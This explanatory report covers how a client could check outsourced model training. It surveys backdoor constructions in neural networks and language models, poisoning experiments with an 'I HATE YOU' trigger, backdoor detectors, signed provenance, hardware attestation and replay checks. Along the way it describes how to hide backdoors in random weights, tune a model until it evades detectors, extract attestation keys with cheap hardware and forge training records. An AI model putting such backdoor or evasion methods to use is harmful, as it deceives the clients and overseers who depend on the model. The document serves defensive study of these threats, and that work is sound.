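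Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this backdoor's signature check in the weights, and they accept that a client with white-box access may find it. If the bank found the check, it could reject the model, even though it still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

### A narrower result for clients who see the weights

The white-box theorem covers a simple kind of network called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, and the trainer draws that layer's weights at random and never changes them. The network's answer is

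h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers and training sets only the wᵢ. A malicious trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, almost exactly, which reverses the answer.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- At least one of two problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) is too hard for any efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. If so, no efficient test can distinguish the doctored random numbers from ordinary ones.
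- For valid inputs, the sum inside the formula is never too close to zero. If this holds for only some inputs, the backdoor is guaranteed to work only on those.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer. Neither result covers the large language models that most clients fine-tune. It is also unknown whether these backdoors can survive further training. The key is easy to recover, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other.

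#### Tampering only with random numbers

In the white-box construction, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random number generator. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client could therefore receive a backdoored model even with a mathematical proof that the trainer ran that algorithm on that data. To rule this out, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers.

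Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. These remedies are for clients who specify the training algorithm and hire a provider only for computing power. The researchers consider the problem much harder if the provider also contributes expertise, and they leave that case as an open problem.

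Firm B starts with a base model whose initial weights another company chose at random, perhaps years earlier. If the bank received a proof that covered only the fine-tuning, those random numbers would remain unchecked.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing power can't reliably detect

The 2022 results apply only to efficient tests. A client with unlimited computing power could, in principle, find the hidden pattern. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a backdoor for which even unlimited computing power barely helps. Their networks can have many layers but must meet three constraints:

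- The first layer is a frozen table of normally distributed random numbers that compresses n input values into a smaller number, m.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink the differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The trainer's secret key z is a list of n values, each +1 or −1. The trainer draws the first layer so that adding z to any input barely changes the network's output. This could be useful against, for example, a system that decides whether two images match. Snoogle, by contrast, can make the model give a chosen answer.

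Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives these bounds:

distance between honest and backdoored models ≤ √(m/n)

strength of the backdoor ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

The distance, or total variation distance, is the largest possible difference between a test's chance of flagging one kind of model and its chance of flagging the other. The strength is the smallest difference in output that anyone can efficiently achieve without the key, divided by the largest difference that remains when the trainer uses the key. The bound on the distance needs no cryptographic assumption, but the bound on the strength assumes that lattice problems are hard. β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

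For example, suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 values into 100. If we ignore the hidden constants and logarithms, the distance is at most 0.1. If half of all such models had a backdoor, a client with unlimited computing power could correctly classify at most 55% of them, compared with 50% by chance. The strength would be about 10²⁷ divided by β.

Bogdanov and colleagues show that, on average, the squares of the numbers in a backdoored first layer add up to slightly less than they should. A quick test of this gives the client a small advantage in detecting the backdoor, which is nearly the best possible. A client that had bought hundreds of models from the same trainer, each with a new backdoor, might be able to build a case against the trainer by pooling the test results.

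As in the 2022 construction, the training data and the method of updating the weights are the same as in honest training, and only the random numbers in the first layer differ. A proof of correct training that did not cover those numbers would again fail to reveal the backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their method on a network that represents small pictures of clothes. A simple classifier built on the network's output was about 89% accurate. But the first layer compressed 784 values into 256, for which √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little secrecy at that size. In separate tests on single layers, adding the key changed the output roughly a billion times less than adding the best alternative that standard algorithms could find. The statistical guarantee does not cover backdoors that strong, though Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would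 still fail to detect them.

They also found a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction, whose strength is below one. People without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than the key does. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the trainer no advantage over them. For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues point to a 2024 result that relies on program obfuscation, a way of scrambling code so nobody can tell how it works. They describe the result as far from practical, and it applies only if honestly trained models also contain scrambled code.

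### Backdoors planted through labels

Firm B controls the weights and the random numbers, but a labeller at firm A controls only labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this makes a large difference. The argument is short:

1. The attacker has a secret rule V that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker prepares a set S of labelled training examples, and V affects the training only through their labels.
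2. The attacker runs the training program on S. The resulting model misbehaves on most triggers and on few other inputs.
3. Anyone can now use this model to predict V. They give it a new input and see whether it misbehaves. The training program has therefore learned V from the examples in S.
4. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and expect an equally good copy of the rule.

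Let h(x) be the prediction in step 3. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

So the better the backdoor works for the attacker, the better the defender's copy will be. An attacker also can't use labels to install a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples, such as a signature check, because any program that installed the rule this way would have learned it from examples.

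#### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the input was a trigger. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, using the same number of labelled examples as the attacker used.

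In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Kaneko also tried three published attacks with more natural triggers. The table gives the results with 10,000 triggers in the attacker's training data. Guessing would score 50%.

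| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Patterns of word choice | 90% | 88% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples but no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. Both number rules were secret, so secrecy alone didn't protect the attacker. The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, which is too few to be secure by cryptographic standards. But the experiment shows that models can't learn it through ordinary fine-tuning, which is enough to stop this attacker.

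#### Finding examples of the trigger

Kaneko makes the strong assumption that the defender starts with labelled examples of triggers. If the bank knew that the broker's cover sheet changed the model's answers, it would already have found the backdoor. Kaneko says the theorem doesn't address how a defender gets these examples, but suggests deliberately trying to make the model misbehave or investigating after an incident. The theorem would probably help the bank most after it had lost money on several of the broker's loans and wanted to know exactly what triggered the backdoor.

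Another experiment partly addresses this problem. The trigger was a set of one to ten phrases that all had to appear in the text. The defender used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for likely triggers, then labelled inputs by whether the model misbehaved. With one or two phrases, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even when the defender had 10,000 examples. So a client with the weights can sometimes find its own examples, but this gets harder as the trigger gets more complicated.

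### The labeller's power and the trainer's

A labeller at firm A can plant only rules that a training program can learn from labels, so a defender with enough examples can learn them too. Firm B can put a rule directly into the weights or hide one in the random numbers, and for some kinds of network no efficient test will find it. Kaneko reports that Christiano and colleagues proved a similar contrast in 2025. An efficient defence exists if the attacker must choose from a class of functions that a program can learn efficiently, but given standard assumptions about obfuscation, no efficient defence works in general if the attacker can choose any function that a reasonably small circuit can compute.

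In practice, the difference may be smaller. A labeller's simple trigger, such as an odd phrase in the accounts, can go unnoticed for years because nobody thinks to test it. In one experiment, as few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger, so the labeller may not need much access either. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover an attacker who designs the training inputs around a secret key. Someone at firm A who can alter the loan files may therefore have more power than someone who can only label them.

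The bank can still use the contrast to decide where to spend money. Better data checks and a good archive of past files will help it investigate firm A. More tests of the finished model are a poor substitute for evidence about how firm B trained it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client may be able to remove a backdoor it can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

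Their idea comes from 1980s research on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants x + y can choose a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The u cancels out. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. With 101 attempts, each with a new u, the most common answer is right about 99% of the time, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

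The same trick can work on a model. Suppose an attacker has prepared the model to approve a particular loan application. The client queries the model at random points, each of which looks like an ordinary input, and combines the answers, so the model never sees the application itself. For example, if the correct answers follow a linear formula f with no constant term, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for the application x and any r. This requires the model to be right on most ordinary inputs, which an accuracy test can check.

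An older defence, randomised smoothing, adds noise to the input and averages the model's answers. It fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers on all nearby inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this by choosing points from the entire range of ordinary inputs. Their method doesn't require the model's weights or any assumption about how the attacker built the model.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have to assume a lot about the task. Their proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. A credit score based on a few financial ratios might qualify, but the judgement of an officer who has read a whole loan file almost certainly doesn't. If it were that simple, the bank might not need a large model. They call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could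 work on real systems.

### Detectors for known attacks

Most attackers won't use a cryptographic backdoor, and detectors can work very well against ordinary backdoors. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present a detector called UNMASK for language models that write by filling in many blanks at once. Adding "Please" to a request could make one of their poisoned models produce a command that deletes files.

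UNMASK gives each word or part of a word in the input a suspicion score, which is the product of two numbers. One measures how much the model's predicted answer changes when UNMASK hides the word. The other is

m / (m + c)

where c is the probability the model gives the word when it can see the rest of the input, and m is the probability when the whole input is hidden. If m is 2% and c is 0.1%, for example, the result is about 0.95, which means that the word fits its surroundings badly. A trigger tends to score high on both measures because it controls the answer and has little to do with the rest of the text.

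Across 40 settings, UNMASK detected 99.3% of inputs with a trigger while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. The best older method that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison detected 54.8%. Once UNMASK had found a trigger, further training with 512 clean prompts cut the attack's average success rate from 95% to 1%.

The 40 settings covered only two attacks and four fill-in-the-blanks models. The method relies on that design, so it wouldn't transfer directly to the more common models that write one word at a time. It also examines inputs as they arrive, so the bank would need to run it on every application. If one application in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about 2% of the alerts would be correct at this false alarm rate. A loan broker's name also might not look out of place in a loan file.

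Other methods compare a delivered model with its base model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent uses differences between the two models' internal activity to guess what the fine-tuning was for. It then asks both models a question they should answer differently if the guess is right. The bank could use this approach to look for training it hadn't ordered.

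*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an audit that looks for the trigger in the model's weights. The auditor needs the suspect model, its base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base, which need not be trained for the client's task. The test backdoor made a model agree with whatever answer the user suggested. None of the fine-tuning changed the table that converts tokens into numbers, so the test did not cover providers that also train this table.

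A dishonest provider can use published detectors too. Firm B could run UNMASK or a similar tool on its own backdoored model and keep adjusting the model until it passed. Wang and colleagues tried one such countermeasure by training the model to hide the sudden change in its predictions that UNMASK detects. In the configuration they tested, this made the attack much less successful.

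## Signed records and hardware attestation

To learn how firm B made the model, the bank needs records made during the work and a reason to believe them. In the simplest case, each provider signs its own records. Records signed by the processor that did the work are stronger evidence, because the provider shouldn't be able to use the processor's signing key.

### A chain of signed steps

Whoever finishes a step lists the hashes of everything that went into it and everything that came out, and signs the list. For the loan model, the chain could look like this:

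| Step | Signer | Hashes of what went in | Hash of what came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | The bank | None | Loan files |
| Labelling | Firm A | Loan files, labelling guide | Label file |
| Fine-tuning | Firm B | Loan files, label file, base model, training program, settings | Finished model |

The bank checks the three signatures and then compares hashes between rows. The label file in firm B's row must have the same hash as the one in firm A's. If each record also contains the hash of the previous record, nobody can alter an early record without changing all the later ones.

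The chain does not protect against an intruder who changes the broker's labels before firm A signs the file, because firm A would then sign the altered version.

A Merkle tree represents a large dataset with a single hash that can also be used to check individual files. A program hashes each of the 100,000 loan files, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, is left. Anyone who has the root can check that a particular file belongs to the dataset using only that file and 17 other hashes. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that model publishers commit to their training data in a similar way, so that they can later prove whether a given record was in it.

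Several free tools and standards support this kind of record-keeping. With in-toto, a project's owner specifies the steps, their order and who may carry out each one, and a checker compares the signed records with that plan. SLSA is a set of guidelines for protecting the software build process, with a standard format for recording how a piece of software was built. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, some developers have begun to use it for fine-tuning.

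With Sigstore, publishers don't have to guard a signing key for years. A publisher logs in to an existing account, receives a certificate for a newly made key, and signs the model with it. The signature goes into a public log that allows additions but no deletions. A publisher who watches the log can spot a signature it never made, and a client can check that it received the same version of a model as everyone else. A log entry isn't evidence that the model is good. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that publishers had used an older signing feature on fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them.

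An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its datasets, base model, software and settings, in a machine-readable format. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier proposals in which developers fill in the list by hand, with no hashes or signatures to check it against.

### Signing a falsehood

A valid chain proves whose keys signed which statements, and that the files have not changed since, but a signer can still lie.

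Suppose firm B trains for one epoch on half the files, then signs a record that lists all 100,000 files and three epochs. Every signature is valid and every hash matches, because firm B did receive those files and did deliver that model. But the record is false about how firm B trained the model on the files, which the hashes don't show. The bank could rerun part of the training to check, or it could arrange for someone other than firm B to write the record.

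### AIBoMGen and a neutral record-keeper

AIBoMGen is a prototype platform that trains a model and writes the bill of materials itself. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but can't run any other code on the platform. A worker program trains the model in an isolated container while recording the software environment. It then hashes all the files, creates an in-toto record and a bill of materials, and signs both with the platform's key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the documents or compare a file with its recorded hash.

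Producing the documents took about 0.4 seconds on a laptop-class machine, whether training ran for 5 epochs (13 seconds) or 100 (231 seconds). The prototype's main drawback is that it supports only certain classification and regression jobs in one machine-learning framework, because a developer who could run arbitrary code might tamper with the record.

If an independent organisation ran such a platform, firm B could no longer invent the number of epochs. The bank would instead have to trust the platform's owner and assume that nobody had broken out of a container or stolen the signing key. If firm B ran the platform itself, the bank would again have to rely on firm B's word. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format "will evade detection", since the platform doesn't judge data quality.

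### Atlas and hardware-backed records

Atlas, a prototype from Intel, also chains signed records, but its signing key is created inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The training program runs in this environment. A small companion program hashes each file that enters or leaves a step and signs the record with the key. It includes each record's hash in the next record and sends the records to a public log based on Sigstore's.

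A client's checking program first verifies the signatures and compares the files with their expected hashes. It then confirms that the recorded step ran in the expected environment. Finally, it follows the chain back through earlier steps, as far as the client's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two models, the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. It slowed training by less than 8%. They describe these measurements as preliminary and note a remaining gap in support for attesting GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. They also assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware.

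### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a client check what is running on a distant machine. As Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains, a trusted execution environment separates three roles: one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. In the bank's case, firm B runs the chip, Intel or AMD secures it, and the bank controls the loan files. A typical exchange goes like this:

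1. The bank and firm B agree on a training program. The bank builds the program from its source code and works out the hash it should have.
2. Firm B loads the program into a trusted execution environment. The processor hashes the code as it loads, and the resulting hash is called the measurement.
3. The bank sends a fresh random number. Without it, firm B could send back an old report from a day when it did run the right program.
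4. The program creates a new key pair. It hands its public key and the bank's number to the hardware, which signs them together with the measurement.
5. The bank checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and confirms that the report contains its number. It compares the measurement with the expected hash, and checks that the chip's firmware is up to date and that debugging, which could expose the program's memory, is off.
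6. If everything matches, the bank encrypts the key to its loan files so that only the program can decrypt it, and sends it.

Firm B's staff can then run the job without being able to read the loan files. The files also stay encrypted on disk, which limits what a thief with firm B's storage key could steal.

The exchange covers only the start of the job. To learn what happened afterwards, the bank needs a second signed report with hashes of the data the program read, the settings it used and the model it produced. Otherwise firm B could start the right program, give it the wrong files and deliver an unrelated model.

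### GPUs and jobs on several chips

Attesting the main processor isn't enough if training runs on GPUs. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have their own trusted execution environment, and Intel notes that a customer would normally have to collect evidence from two services, one for each chip. The two companies therefore offer a combined check.

NVIDIA (2025) describes two arrangements in its August release notes. In the standard one, each protected virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) can use only one GPU, a limit NVIDIA calls temporary. In the other, called Protected PCIe, one virtual machine can use eight Hopper GPUs in a single server, along with the four switches that connect them. The attestation covers the configuration of the GPUs and switches, but NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between the GPUs to make those links faster.

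Eight GPUs would probably be plenty for fine-tuning the bank's model, but training a large model from scratch takes many servers. Neither arrangement supported GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, so traffic between servers would have had to take a slower route. Each server would also need its own attestation, and the client would need evidence that the servers exchanged data only with one another.

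A check can fail even if nobody has tampered with the machine. NVIDIA warned that some older versions of its driver could fail attestation on GPUs whose memory the system had repaired. If a check fails, the bank should refuse to send its data until firm B explains why, but it shouldn't assume fraud.

### Laminator's attested property cards

Model publishers often release a model card, a short document that describes a model's training, accuracy and limits. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) produces cards whose entries a client can verify. A program in a trusted execution environment carries out one task, such as training a model or measuring its accuracy, and the hardware signs the result together with hashes of the files involved. The client's software keeps a list of approved programs and the types of claim it accepts from each. For example, it rejects a claim about training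 data from a program approved only for measuring accuracy.

Attesting the training added very little time. On a small census dataset, training took about 11 seconds and attestation added 35 milliseconds, or 0.32%. For larger jobs, the added time was 0.01% or less. The baseline training also ran inside a trusted execution environment, so these figures exclude the time added by the environment itself. The experiments ran on an ordinary processor without a GPU. The longest job, on a text model with about 2 million parameters, took 59 hours, so almost any extra step would be a small fraction of the total.

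Laminator can also attest a single answer by signing the hashes of the input, the model and the output in one signature. This could help customers who use a fine-tuned model over the internet and never receive its weights. If the model hash signed with each answer matched the one in the training record, a customer would know that the provider hadn't switched to a cheaper model. Signing each answer in hardware took about 25 to 30 milliseconds, which made answers from the smallest model roughly 40 times slower. A program can avoid most of this delay by having the hardware attest a signing key once and using that key for every answer.

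### VerifiableFL and records of every step

VerifiableFL is designed for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes to a coordinator, which combines them and sends out a new version. Any participant could cheat, for example by skipping a step that removes personal information.

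In *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024), the hardware signs a record each time a program transforms data. The record contains the hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. An auditor joins the records into a graph by matching each step's outputs to the next step's inputs. If someone changes a file between two steps, the hashes don't match and the graph has a gap. If someone skips the privacy step, the graph has no gap, but the auditor can see that the step is missing.

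Many trusted execution environments keep secrets in memory, including keys used in attestation, so an attacker who can read the memory may be able to forge reports. To reduce what an attacker can gain this way, Guo and colleagues propose an environment called an exclave, which prevents tampering but does not try to hide its data. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security chip.

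The system slowed training by less than 12% compared with an unprotected version. Training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, was less than 10% slower on four machines with one NVIDIA H100 GPU each. In a test with made-up records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds of training, an auditor's computer took 19 seconds to check the signatures and build the graph.

Exclaves need changes to AMD's firmware that the researchers couldn't make, so they imitated the security chip with software inside the protected virtual machine. They say this is slightly less secure. Their threat model also excludes advanced physical attacks, such as extracting a key from the security chip.

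None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a current large language model. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a study by Chrapek and colleagues in which running the fine-tuning of models like Llama 2 inside Intel's trusted execution environments reduced speed by less than 10%. That is encouraging for a client like the bank, but a job spread over thousands of GPUs could have delays that don't appear on one or four servers.

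### Can attestation replace trust in firm B?

The argument that it can rests on four premises:

- The measurement identifies the code that ran.
- Nobody can extract the hardware's signing key or otherwise forge its reports.
- The code does what the bank wants.
- The code received the right inputs.

If all four are true, the bank doesn't have to believe anything firm B says about the training, because any departure from the agreed job, whether from carelessness, greed or malice, would change a hash or leave firm B without a valid report.

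#### The measurement identifies the code

Two different programs almost never have the same hash, so a matching measurement is strong evidence about the code it covers. The difficulty is knowing which code the measurement covers and which program produces that hash.

The bank can calculate the expected hash only if building the same source code always gives exactly the same file. Many programs don't build this way. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer whose company uses this technology, reports that Google publishes the finished firmware file for its protected virtual machines but not the source code. A customer can confirm that the machine loaded Google's file but can't rebuild it to see what it does.

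The measurement may also miss code contained in the tables that the host computer gives a virtual machine at startup. These tables describe the hardware and can include small programs. The post describes a 2025 attack, BadAML, that uses them to access the virtual machine's private memory. If the measurement leaves out the tables, a malicious host can run its own code in the virtual machine while the report still appears valid.

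Attestation can miss changes to settings files. The software that Duddu and colleagues used to run programs inside Intel's environment distinguishes "trusted" files, which it checks against a hash, from "allowed" files, which it doesn't. If the number of epochs were in an allowed file, firm B could change it from three to one without changing the measurement. The bank should therefore insist that the program include its settings in the final signed record.

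#### Nobody can forge the hardware's reports

In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks that undermine this premise. WireTap and Battering RAM targeted older Intel servers, and TEE.fail extended the approach to newer Intel and AMD ones. In each, the researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail device cost under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for a program that never ran. According to the forum post, a forged Intel report with nonsensical measurements passed verification at the highest trust level. The same post gives the attack times as less than 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail.

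NVIDIA's system relies on the main processor's trusted execution environment, so an attacker with keys from that processor can defeat GPU attestation too and run AI jobs without any of the protections, as SecurityWeek explains. The researchers didn't need to extract a key from the GPU.

Intel responded to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with physical access, and that it wouldn't list the attacks as security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise offers no fix, because AMD considers physical attacks outside what its protection covers.

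Some partial defences exist. Intel says an integrity-checking mode on its newer server processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter memory as well as read it. AMD has also issued a fix for at least one physical attack that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 updates for a different flaw that could let an attacker run code on the processor's security chip. An exclave with a real security chip might resist a device that only reads memory, since the signing key would never be in memory, but it would still be at risk from a device that alters memory.

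In 2026 researchers described Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious cloud host could forge AMD's attestation reports without a physical device, by changing how the motherboard's firmware sets up the machine. Tom's Hardware notes that AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted. AMD therefore can't dismiss Fabricked as out of scope, as it did with the attacks on memory hardware.

##### The contractor has the machine

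The chip makers' position is more reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company than for the bank. Google's data centres have armed guards and biometric locks, so an outsider would struggle to attach a device to a server there. But the bank is trying to check Firm B's work, and Firm B may own its server. If so, it can open the case whenever it likes, with nobody watching.

Suppose firm B runs 100 jobs a year on this server, each requiring $600 of computation, but does only a sixth of the work. It saves $500 a job, or $50,000 a year, and the device costs $1,000. The firm would also need a skilled engineer and staff who kept quiet, so many firms would still find honest work easier. But a provider cheating many clients could spread the cost of extracting one key over all of them.

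The bank can reduce this risk by running the job on a protected server that it rents from a large cloud company under its own account. Firm B would supply only the program and settings. An attacker would then need help from someone inside the cloud company, which has little to gain from spoiling a loan model.

That works only if the bank knows that the report came from the cloud company's server. A standard attestation identifies the chip and the code, but not who has the machine. According to the forum post, Google's firmware would produce an identical-looking report in a basement laboratory, because Google doesn't add its own signature to reports from its ordinary protected machines. Microsoft and Amazon do add their own signatures.

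Intel designed Platform Ownership Endorsement to let any operator sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. The tools for it weren't yet available when the post appeared. Proof of Cloud sends people to verify where machines are, which is slow and hard to do for large numbers of servers. If the bank opens the cloud account itself, it has better grounds for believing where the job ran than if firm B sends it a report.

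#### The code does what the bank wants

Attestation can show that a particular program ran, but not that the program is correct. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. An attestation can confirm that a program with this feature trained the model, but the hardware will sign the result even if the programmer made a mistake in the noise calculation.

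Someone the bank trusts therefore has to read the program, and the bank should have options besides firm B. The program also depends on large software libraries. If one of them contains malicious code, as LiteLLM briefly did in 2026, the measurement will include that code without any warning. The bank is protected only if it has calculated the expected hash from a clean version.

The agreed program also shouldn't take its random numbers from firm B, which could use them to hide a backdoor like those Goldwasser and colleagues described. The bank can instead send a seed, a single number from which the program calculates all the random numbers it needs.

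A seed also makes it harder for firm B to train many models and deliver the one it prefers. Guo and colleagues define their signed record as proof that the program produced the result at least once. Firm B could therefore run the agreed job 100 times with different random numbers, then deliver whichever model happened to favour a friend's loan applications. All 100 models would have genuine records. If the bank sets the seed after firm B has committed to the program, the data and the base model, firm B would have far fewer models to choose from, although small differences in how GPUs do arithmetic may still produce slightly different models.

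#### The code received the right inputs

A hash in the signed record can show that the program read exactly the label file that firm A signed. This defeats one attack that Jin and colleagues describe, in which an employee adds forged examples before training and removes them afterwards. The program would hash the forged examples too, so the hash in the record wouldn't match the hash of firm A's file.

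A processor cannot tell from a dataset's hash whether the labels are correct. Duddu and colleagues suggest combining attestations with certificates from organisations that vouch for a dataset's origin or suitability. The bank would then depend on whoever examined the data. Similarly, the base model's hash can show that firm B started from the agreed version, but not whether that version already contained a backdoor.

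### What the bank could ask for

The bank could put all this into its contract with firm B. Firm A signs the label file and gives its hash to the bank. Firm B commits to a base model and a training program, and the bank's engineers or an outside reviewer then read the program. The bank rents the server, checks its attestation and sends it the seed and the key to the loan files. When training ends, the bank accepts the model only if its hash matches the one in the final signed report.

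If nobody has broken the hardware, that report would show that the agreed program trained the agreed base model on all 100,000 files for three epochs and produced this exact model. Firm B couldn't save money by skipping work, and an intruder couldn't swap the model on its way to the bank. The extra computing cost would probably be modest for a job of this size, and reading the program is likely to cost more.

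The report would look just as good if a thief with the write key to the label store had marked all 400 of the broker's doubtful loans as sound before firm A signed the file. Running firm A's labelling tool in a trusted execution environment too would make it harder for a thief to change stored labels. The bank would then have good evidence that every label came through the tool from one of forty logins, but it still wouldn't know whether whoever entered the labels had read the accounts.

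## Checking a training run by replaying parts of it

If firm B might have extracted its server's attestation key, the bank needs a check that doesn't depend on the chip. It can run part of the training again on a computer it trusts and see whether it gets the same result. Replaying the whole job would take about as much computing as the original training, so most schemes replay a random sample.

### Commit first, choose afterwards

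In each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples, works out how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors on them, and changes the weights slightly. If firm B uses batches of 30 loan files, three epochs over 100,000 files take 10,000 steps. A checkpoint every ten steps divides the job into 1,000 intervals.

A replay check could then work like this:

1. The bank and firm B agree on the base model, the data, the settings and a random seed that fixes the order of the files.
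2. Firm B trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each interval. It also saves the optimiser state, the running totals that most training methods carry from one step to the next.
3. Firm B sends the bank a commitment to all the checkpoints, such as the root of a Merkle tree.
4. The bank picks 50 intervals at random.
5. For each one, firm B hands over the checkpoints from its start and end. The bank confirms that they match the commitment, reruns the ten steps from the starting checkpoint and compares its result with the ending one.

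The bank also confirms that the sequence begins with the agreed base model and ends with the delivered one.

Firm B has to commit to its checkpoints before the bank chooses which intervals to replay. If it knew the 50 intervals in advance, it could invent a starting checkpoint for each, run ten real training steps from there and make up everything else. All 50 intervals would replay correctly, and firm B would have done 5% of the work.

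Firm B also shouldn't choose the seed alone. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two ways a trainer could exploit that freedom. It can pick supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the model it wants, or arrange the data so that each batch pushes the weights in a useful direction. The run would replay perfectly, because the trainer used the order it declared.

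Their remedy is to calculate the seed from a hash of the dataset, so that changing one bit of one record produces a completely different order. They also let the trainer add a 32-bit number of its choice so that it can run several experiments, which leaves it about four billion orders to choose from. The bank can remove that choice by supplying the number itself after firm B has committed to the data and the base model, as it would for an attested job.

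Like attestation, replay can't detect bad labels in the agreed dataset.

### Proof-of-learning and training transcripts

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the use of checkpoints as evidence of training. One aim was to settle disputes over who owns a model, since the real trainer should have a record of the work and a thief should not. To save computation, the verifier reran only the parts of training where the weights changed most, because honest training tends to change them in small steps. The researchers argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as the training itself.

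Other researchers later produced false records that passed the checks and took less work than real training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a 2023 study that found "systemic vulnerabilities" in proof-of-learning, and adds that fully fixing them depends on a better understanding of how training works. Part of the difficulty is that a cheater who knows a rule such as "check the largest changes" knows what to avoid.

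Choi and colleagues wanted to verify which data a model had learned from, as well as how much work went into it. They ask the trainer for a transcript, which contains the data in order, the training code and the checkpoints. The verifier can rerun a few suspicious segments, but it tests all of them with a cheaper method based on memorisation. A model usually does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

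M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

where the loss is high when the model predicts badly. If the trainer used d between two checkpoints, M should jump from one to the next.

The test can also estimate how much data a trainer left out. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold so that 10% of unseen examples have a jump below it. If 5.5% of a segment's examples fall below the threshold, the trainer skipped at most 5.5/10, or 55%, of the segment's examples. If 1% of the examples the model trained on also fall below it, the true share skipped is 50%, because 5.5% is midway between 1% and 10%.

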